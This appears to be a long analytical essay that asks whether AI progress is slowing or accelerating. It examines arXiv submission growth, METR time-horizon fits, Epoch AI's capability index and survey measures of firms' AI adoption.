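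This is good circumstantial evidence, though some of it conflicts with Contaldi's explanation. Particle physics is a natural comparison because its theorists and experimenters share conferences and a publishing culture. Growth sped up among theorists and slowed among experimenters, as his explanation predicts, but both groups ended up equally far above their trends. He attributes the equal gap to the experimenters' trend being noisy and almost flat. In the one survey available to him, mathematicians used a popular AI coding tool less than researchers in any other field, yet their output rose most. He concludes that what the tools can do matters more than how many people use a particular product. Mathematicians could also be using other AI tools, which a survey about one coding product would miss.

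The claim that the surge lies outside AI refers to departures from a trend. The trend for AI was already very steep, so cs.AI could grow by 43% without exceeding it. In raw numbers, computer science accounted for about half of the rise in arXiv submissions, and it grew by more than 40%. Mathematics gained 4,258 papers between the two Septembers, which Contaldi gives as 62% of the increase outside computer science, so that increase was about 6,900. arXiv as a whole received about 13,700 more submissions than the 26,646 that RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives for September 2025.

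Contaldi's paper is also an example of what it describes. Contaldi, the only author, directed an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft in less than four hours. He estimates the work would normally have taken at least a week. The paper is a preprint dated 27 October 2026, and he plans to revise it with complete figures for October. Its main totals agree with arXiv's own, but other researchers should repeat the breakdown by field before anyone relies on the details.

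If his explanation is right, arXiv's total now partly measures how widely scientists use AI, which makes it a poor guide to the stage of AI research. The total also doesn't fit a single logistic curve, because its growth rose from about 9% a year before 2022 to 17% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. A new source of papers on top of an older trend would produce this pattern, as fracking did in American oil production.

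### More authors

The number of papers exactly equals the number of authors multiplied by the average number of papers per author if a paper with four authors counts as a quarter of a paper for each. Li and colleagues used this identity to measure how much each factor contributed to the growth in computer science papers on arXiv. Between 2022 and 2025, growth in the number of authors accounts for 98.9% of the increase and growth in output per author for 1.1%. If each paper counts only for its first author, the shares are 91.1% and 8.9%.

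It would be easy to conclude that researchers have not become more productive. But the average hides a change in who is publishing:

| Authors in computer science on arXiv | Number | Papers per author, 2021 | Papers per author, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in 2021 and 2025 | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Active in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Returning in 2025 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |

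Authors who published in both years raised their output by 41%. The newcomers each wrote much less, and there were so many of them that the overall average stayed at about half a paper. The additional papers therefore come mostly from additional people. The increase among authors who published in both years may not be due to AI tools, since many of them will have become more senior or joined larger groups in those four years.

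*The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. It found that papers per faculty member in AI had doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 a year, and it expects the yearly number of AI papers in its data to more than triple between 2024 and 2030. Much of the difference arises because Chen, Duan and colleagues divide by faculty alone, while Li and colleagues count students as authors too. A professor who takes on more doctoral students therefore seems more productive in the first study. Teams have also grown, from an average of 2.6 authors per computer science paper on arXiv in 2010–2012 to 4.8 in 2023–2025, so each author's name appears on more papers even though each author's share of the work has shrunk.

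The number of authors cannot grow forever, because the supply of researchers is limited. About three quarters of those who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. The yearly number of newcomers with a background only in other fields grew 20-fold over that period, compared with sevenfold for those who had already published in computer science. Many came from medicine, the life sciences and engineering. This looks like a method spreading among existing scientists. Such a spread would follow an S-curve that levels off at the number of interested scientists, which nobody has estimated.

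The count could also fall quickly if fewer new authors joined. More than half of the authors active in 2021 posted no computer science paper on arXiv in 2025, so the count stays steady only if many newcomers replace them. A fall for this reason would not show that AI had stopped improving.

### AI-assisted writing

AI tools might raise the number of papers by helping each researcher write more. The best-known estimate comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 2.1 million preprints. The study used a detector to find abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and assumed that each author started using AI with their first such abstract. After that point, authors produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026)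 gives the average increases as 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mainly social sciences).

The study's method of dating adoption is a problem because authors are more likely to be wrongly flagged in months when they submit more papers. If a detector wrongly flags one abstract in ten, an author who submits one paper in a month has a 10% chance of becoming an "adopter" that month, but one who submits five has a 41% chance. Adoption dates therefore tend to fall in busy periods, and authors whose output is already rising are more likely to be flagged at all.

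Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this can produce the whole pattern. They simulated authors whose output did not depend on AI, applied the same rule and still found a rise after "adoption". They also found the rise in real arXiv data when they used signals unrelated to AI, such as random flags and neutral keywords, and when they used papers from before ChatGPT. These results leave the size of any effect from AI writing tools unknown, but they do not prove that there was none.

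Contaldi's totals avoid the problem because they do not depend on a detector. If a fifth of authors had raised their output by 36%, the total would have been about 7% higher. Outside computer science, growth stayed at its usual 8% a year from 2022 to 2025, which suggests that chatbots had at most a modest effect on the number of papers there. A modest effect could be hidden if something else slowed growth at the same time. Evidence of a large effect appears only with the more autonomous tools of late 2025.

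Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth in mathematics papers on arXiv between September 2025 and September 2026 to more authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. The number of mathematicians with more than five papers in September rose from 3 in 2025 to 53 in 2026, but they still wrote a small part of the total.

Survey papers, which summarise other research, could easily be mass-produced. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, found 10,063 in computer science on arXiv between 2020 and 2024, with the number growing faster from 2022 or 2023. They describe more than five reviews of the same new software standard appearing within about a month. Such papers may well waste readers' time, but there are too few to explain much of the growth. They average about 2,000 a year, whereas the figures from Li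 and colleagues imply about 77,500 computer science papers in 2021.

### Limits on submissions

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris presents the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, after the record September produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many poor papers, according to The Insider.

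The limit affects the count less than one might expect, because a paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so co-authors can take turns uploading. Contaldi calculates that at most 23.5% of the mathematics papers in September could have exceeded the limit, because the others had no author with three or more papers that month. By 23 October, arXiv had listed 31,672 submissions for the month, compared with 27,692 in all of October 2025. Submissions per weekday had not fallen below September's level.

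Other rules remove particular kinds of paper. arXiv now requires reviews and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before authors post them. According to The Decoder, arXiv never officially accepted such papers, though moderators used to let some through. Since January 2026, researchers have needed a personal endorsement to submit unless they have both an institutional email address and an earlier paper in the field. Conferences have begun to impose limits too. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most one submission with no eligible reviewer among its authors.

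These measures could flatten the counts while researchers keep writing more. Papers can also move to other sites. RMF24 describes a new one, Hexagon, that collects AI-generated papers that people still need to check and understand. If authors used it instead of arXiv, arXiv's total could level off just as AI began to write even more of the literature. Anyone who fits a logistic curve to the figures after October 2026 would then risk mistaking the effect of a moderation policy for a limit on growth.

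### Papers and progress

A rising number of papers would be better evidence of progress in AI if each paper contributed about as much as before. In science generally, there are good reasons to doubt that it does. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) divided the rate of progress in various industries by research effort. It found that doubling the density of components on computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing exponentially only because research effort kept growing too.

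Their result depends on measuring progress in per cent. Doubling every two years multiplies density about a million times over forty years, so productivity measured in components added per researcher rose enormously. Both measures are valid, but the percentage is more relevant to how long exponential growth can last. If each doubling takes more researchers than the last, growth slows once the number of researchers stops rising.

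A rough version of the same calculation is possible for AI. In Epoch AI's September data, the best score on the ECI rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 points in 2025. The conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's study accepted 14,399 and 19,800 papers in those years, so the gain per thousand papers fell from about 1.1 points to 0.6. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and the large gain in 2024 came mostly from two reasoning models. Papers may also take years to affect products, and companies improve their models partly by spending more on computing. Still, the number of accepted papers grew by more than a third in 2025 while measured progress slowed.

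In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans make the stronger claim that publishing a very large number of papers can itself slow a field's progress. They analysed citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more, citations went disproportionately to papers already well known, and the list of the most-cited papers changed less. They argue that readers who cannot keep up fall back on familiar work, which makes it harder for new ideas to get attention.

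The main topics of AI research have changed quickly even as the field has grown. The conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's study published fewer than 340 papers a year on language models until 2022 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, a method of generating images, rose from about 128 to 2,101 in the same three years. Large language models overtook reinforcement learning as the most common topic during 2024, when the field was bigger than ever. This doesn't necessarily make AI an exception to what Chu and Evans found, because they measured whether the most-cited work changes, and thousands of new papers on language models could all build on the same few famous ones. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, because a paper can be useful to engineers who never cite it.

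Direct evidence about the quality of AI papers is mixed. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the number of papers whose results others could reproduce grew nearly 24-fold, from about 305 to 7,265, more than twice as fast as the total number of papers. This estimate is uncertain because it applies success rates from an earlier attempt to reproduce just 22 papers, and a reproducible paper isn't necessarily an important one.

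The papers have also become harder to read. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, scored abstracts from the NeurIPS conference on a standard scale of reading ease, where 100 is easiest. The average fell from about 24 in 1987 to 13 in 2024. Exaggerated language became about 50% more common between 2015 and 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues add that complex writing used to correlate with higher quality, but in papers written with AI it correlates with lower quality, so readers and reviewers have lost a quick way to judge a paper. Acceptance has also become a less certain sign of quality, because reviewers use AI too. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a large machine-learning conference in late 2025.

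Mathematics may soon provide a clearer test of whether more papers mean more progress. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that AI-written papers often explain their results badly, even when the results are correct, and that he can no longer look through all the new papers without AI tools. The extra papers may be a real gain if progress means proving more theorems, but the gain is smaller if it means that mathematicians understand more. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined about 2.5 million papers from five disciplines and found that language models had had only a limited effect on research as a whole, but its data end in 2025, just before the surge in mathematics.

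Finally, the papers increasingly leave out the work closest to the frontier. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size of the training data or how long training took. Companies produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, so a discovery behind the next frontier model may never appear in a paper. The number of papers could therefore keep doubling after progress at these companies stalled, or level off while their models kept improving.

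## Whether measured AI capabilities are slowing or speeding up

Scores on almost any single AI test follow an S-curve, whether or not AI capability does, because the test has a maximum score. Researchers have therefore built measures without a fixed maximum, but they disagree about how to interpret them and how far they apply to work outside a test.

### Why a single benchmark levels off

Every benchmark levels off eventually because no score can pass 100%. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

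In an item-response model, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score, rises with ability. It was −2.9 at 5% and 3.7 at 97.6%. If it rose steadily between the two dates, it rose by about 0.47 a month. The score would then have gained 12 percentage points a month when it stood at 50% but only one point a month at the end, even though the models were improving at a constant rate.

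The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can produce a false plateau, since a model gets no credit for solving a problem whose answer key is wrong, and scores then level off below 100%.

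The ECI avoids the limit by linking benchmarks of different difficulty. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, and a better model scores 99% and 60%. The easy test hardly separates them, but the hard one does, and the first model's two scores show how far apart the tests are in difficulty. Epoch AI can extend the scale upwards for as long as someone writes harder tests, but the resulting index is hard to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is working time, and it also has no maximum, at least in principle.

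### METR's series and its doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon because high benchmark scores revealed little about what models could do in the real world. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, and about four people typically attempt each one. METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

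For each model, METR then fits the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects how able the model is, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. METR's figures for GPT-5 on its older suite, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes, were 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Tasks therefore had to be more than five times shorter for the model to succeed four times in five instead of every other time. By the same equation, each doubling in length cut the odds of success by about 43%.

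The release date plays no part in estimating a horizon. It comes in afterwards, when METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its date and draws a straight line, which amounts to exponential growth in hours. In the original study the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the newer suite in January, gives shorter doubling times for later starting points:

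| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

On a single logistic curve the doubling time lengthens from the start, so one S-curve in hours would produce the opposite of this record. The 89-day estimate is probably too short, though, because it covers only two years of models and a correction by METR in March lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success, which is still much shorter than seven months.

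By the time METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it had few tasks long enough to measure the best models. The longest take a person about 30 hours. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes this uncertainty to the shortage of very long tasks and to guesswork about how long they take people, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January her median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, and within weeks Opus 4.6 was estimated at half that. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

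Claude Mythos Preview then reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes METR's caution that readings at this level are noisy, and METR treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable on that suite. As with ordinary benchmarks, once models complete nearly all the tasks, their horizons can bunch near the top of the range, and a curve fitted to them would flatten even if the models were still improving.

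### One sigmoid through 15 models

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the main argument that growth in METR's series is already slowing. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models that led the field at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, the same date that *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* reports. METR had also fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

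Both groups used METR's data, but METR fitted an exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid by minimising squared errors in the raw horizons. The few longest horizons therefore largely decide where the sigmoid bends. The sigmoid's mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These figures make sense only if the horizons are in minutes, so the curves typically miss by about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the sigmoid, because it was fitted to minimise this kind of error and METR's exponential was not, and because it has three adjustable numbers rather than two. Ge and colleagues themselves call comparisons of this kind unfair.

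A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value there. On the older suite, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 92 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) had one of 110 minutes. Interpolating between them gives 103 minutes for 6 June, the date of the inflection point. The curve is usually off by only five minutes, so its value that day cannot have been far from 103 minutes, which puts its ceiling a little under three and a half hours.

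METR's later estimates of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview are well above the preprint's ceiling, but they come from the newer task suite, which gives longer horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose 56%, from 137 minutes to 214, when METR changed the tasks. If the ceiling is raised by the same proportion, it becomes about 5.4 hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, although the bottom of its range is just below it, and Mythos Preview is at about three times the adjusted ceiling. Before the preprint appeared in February, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on the newer suite, almost exactly the adjusted ceiling.

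The conversion is rough because it is based on one model, but no plausible conversion would close a threefold gap. The single sigmoid was wrong about where the horizon would stop. As Sandberg and colleagues would expect, it placed its inflection point close to the forecast date and its ceiling not far above the latest reading.

This failure weakens the paper less than it might seem. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They also concede that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, because there were too few models to hold any back.

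### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Their more interesting proposal treats capability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

Here h is the horizon, B the capability of the base model and R the contribution of training it to reason. B and R each follow a logistic curve over time, and R is zero for models that do not reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. In the fit, B's inflection point falls on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and R's falls on 6 June 2026. In this account, bigger models and more data produced the early growth. Growth from those sources was slowing when reasoning models arrived and kept overall capability rising.

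Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when S-curves are stacked in this way. It concerns the product of k logistic curves whose inflection points come at regular intervals α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Each factor grows exponentially at a rate of 1 well before its inflection point and hardly changes well after it. Before time 0 all k factors are growing, so the product f grows at a rate of about k. The rate drops by about 1 each time a factor flattens, and f stays between 1/4 and 1 after the last inflection point. With three factors spaced 4 units apart, the growth rate is close to 3 at first, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.12 at time 14.

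A fixed set of S-curves produces exponential growth for a while, then growth at a falling percentage rate, and then a plateau. Keeping the rate steady requires a new technology each time an old one is exhausted. The paper therefore leaves open its main question, whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

The theorem is narrower than the fitted model because it assumes that every factor was growing from the beginning, so the growth rate can only fall. In the fitted model, reasoning adds nothing until the first reasoning model appears, and growth can speed up at that point, as METR's doubling times suggest it did. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the two parts multiply, and that AI progress has more than two components.

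Their comparison of fits is also weak evidence for sigmoid growth. When they replaced the two logistic parts with exponentials, the mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875, which they take as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible. But METR's simple exponential, with an error of 340, is a special case of that two-part exponential, with γ₂ set to zero. The more flexible curve could do worse only because it wasn't fitted to minimise this error. The two-part models were fitted to maximise the likelihood of the successes and failures METR recorded on individual tasks, and the error in minutes was calculated afterwards.

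In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads OpenAI's figures for perplexity after pretraining as showing that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. That supports the idea that base models had plateaued, but pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2. A logistic curve cannot speed up again after its inflection point, so either something new improved the base models or the fitted curve was wrong. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

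The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, when the two-part model begins to flatten. The readings for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came too early to show which fits better. METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still on an exponential path. That counts against a plateau in the second half of 2026, although a few months is a short time in which to see one.

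### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the earlier data and used them to predict later results, which is a stricter test than comparing how well the curves fit. It then added one observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test, judging them mainly by their errors over the following six months.

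Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of the four measures were accelerating, rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onwards. A pair of lines fit all three best, with one line for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of growth.

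The WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained their models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four different ways. In one, it spread each gain evenly over the days between one record and the next, so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress. The main findings held, and they are better evidence of a change of pace than any count of releases.

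However, none of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the study did not test an S-curve. Five can only speed up, and a sixth is a straight line. The other two, the pair of lines and a line with a possible bend, can slow down but cannot approach a limit as a logistic curve does. The study still counts against the idea that progress was already slowing by early 2026, because a slowdown would have favoured the straight line or a downward bend.

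The ECI shows the size of the change most clearly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8 points a year. With data up to September 2026, the estimate is 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. So growth on the ECI sped up once, in 2024, and has been nearly linear since. Astra came out three months after Ge and colleagues expected reasoning to pass its inflection point, and its score shows no slowdown, though a slowdown measured in hours might not appear on the ECI immediately.

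Public models' scores may miss an acceleration inside the companies. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and published a redacted assessment in November, which Zvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges that progress roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

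This estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and that the pace otherwise didn't change. Readers also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The finding also covers only one company, so it does not conflict with a steady trend in the best public score across the industry.

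### What a doubling is worth

All these comparisons assume that equal steps on a scale are equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's data in October 2026. METR's equation assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length, t, doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t in that equation with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), and fitted it to the results of 26 AI models. They found that difficulty rises with length almost as METR assumes, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all.

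A task's length is therefore only weakly related to its difficulty in that range. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold by METR's measure. The flexible curve also predicts success on unseen tasks better than a straight line by all twelve scores Nguyen and Fithian used, mostly because it is more accurate for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

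The exponential trend still holds despite this, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly match the logarithms of METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's plot therefore seems to track ability rather well, even where it is a poor guide to how long a task a model can complete. Exponential growth in time horizons then corresponds to a steady rise in ability, much like the straight line on the ECI.

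Beyond 30 hours, the shape of the horizon curve would depend on how steeply difficulty rises with task length, which is unknown. If difficulty hardly rises, a small improvement in models could lengthen horizons from days to months, and progress would seem to speed up sharply. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall even while models kept improving.

The human times are another source of error. METR treats them as exact, although they rest on a few successful attempts or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects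 all horizons in the same proportion leaves their growth unchanged. This is an unreviewed blog post with AI-written code, but the reasoning is sound. The author acknowledges one possible error that the check does not cover. If METR recruited better people for the harder tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. On this view, a test can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall have no definite meaning. This is a strong objection to claims about capability in general, but it has less force against narrower ones. For example, whether the length of software tasks that models complete keeps doubling every four months is a factual question that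 people who pay for such work have reason to care about. The objection does mean, however, that an upward or downward bend in the curve for one narrow measure cannot by itself place AI capability as a whole on an S-curve.

### Horizons on real work

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks are easy to test and to train on, since reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. For its November update, METR tried tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

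Hong (2026) found a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, even though two of them held the highest scores on the ECI.

Naam makes the most detailed case that the benchmark trends are misleading. He cites the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps already mentioned and calculates larger ones for the best model available on 1 September 2026. From that model's ECI score, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

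The large ratios result partly from Naam's method. He inferred the 26.7-hour horizon from another index; METR did not measure it, and it lies well beyond the point at which METR stopped trusting its older suite. The internal figures have a firmer basis. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The first two rows of the table show these figures, and the last two show the results of applying METR's equation to them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

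| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October value at 80% success is close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison, so he is right that reliable performance on real work is limited to short tasks. His claim that growth is slow depends on the success threshold. At 80%, the horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. At 50%, it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's four. These are rough estimates from two groups of tasks, and the 80% estimate extrapolates far below the shortest of them. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to give the tools harder work as they improve.

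Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for estimating horizons, which would affect the size of his ratios but not the internal figures. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This remains possible because he has little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI.

The third objection is that some tasks may be impossible, which could explain the difference between the two thresholds. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks that researchers give an agent, perhaps because the request is unclear or the idea does not work. The agent would then need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would stay short even as it improved quickly on the possible tasks. OpenAI's figures fit this to some degree. Success depended less on task length in October than in March,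 as one would expect if more of the remaining failures had causes other than length. Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

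## How far the use of AI has spread

Models that are reliable only on short tasks can still be useful, so the use of AI can spread on a different timetable from its capability. The spread of use is also what logistic curves have described best, starting with hybrid corn. But estimates of current AI use range from under 20% to over 80%, depending on the question and who answers it.

### Firms, workers and employers

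*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. The second covers only generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code.

| Quantity | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

All three figures can be right. Suppose one company has 91 employees, nine others have one each, and only the large company uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are employed by one that does. If 40 people at the large company use it themselves, 40% of workers use AI. Similarly, in the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they use AI the most.

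More than half of businesses in one set of spending records were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) by the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. But the records come from Ramp, a financial technology company whose customers may adopt new software sooner than other firms.

### The Census Bureau's changing question

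The US Census Bureau surveys firms most often. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses in six groups of 200,000, which the bureau contacts in rotation, one every two weeks. From September 2023, it asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Late that year, between 3% and 5% of firms in every size group said yes, according to a chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). By late 2025, the figure for all firms was about 10%. The bureau then changed the question to ask about use "in any of its business functions", and the next figure was 17.3%.

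In November 2025, the new wording of the survey question raised the measured share of firms using AI by about 0.6 in log-odds, more than it grew over the next eleven months. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms that use AI for marketing, administration or finance, which the old question left out. Joining the two series would make it look as if AI spread faster that month than at any time before or since.

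There is no reliable factor for converting one series into the other. Among European firms, use for any purpose is on average five times as common as use in production, but in the US the new question gave a figure only 1.7 times as high as the old one. The ratio also varies by industry. Allen reports that the new wording raised the figure by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing.

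The series broke again in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The bureau put the new name in its question, with a note giving the old one. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first survey with this wording, the share of firms saying they used AI fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small fall in the overall share is poor evidence of a plateau. In the next survey, the overall share was 25.0%.

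### Locating the midpoint

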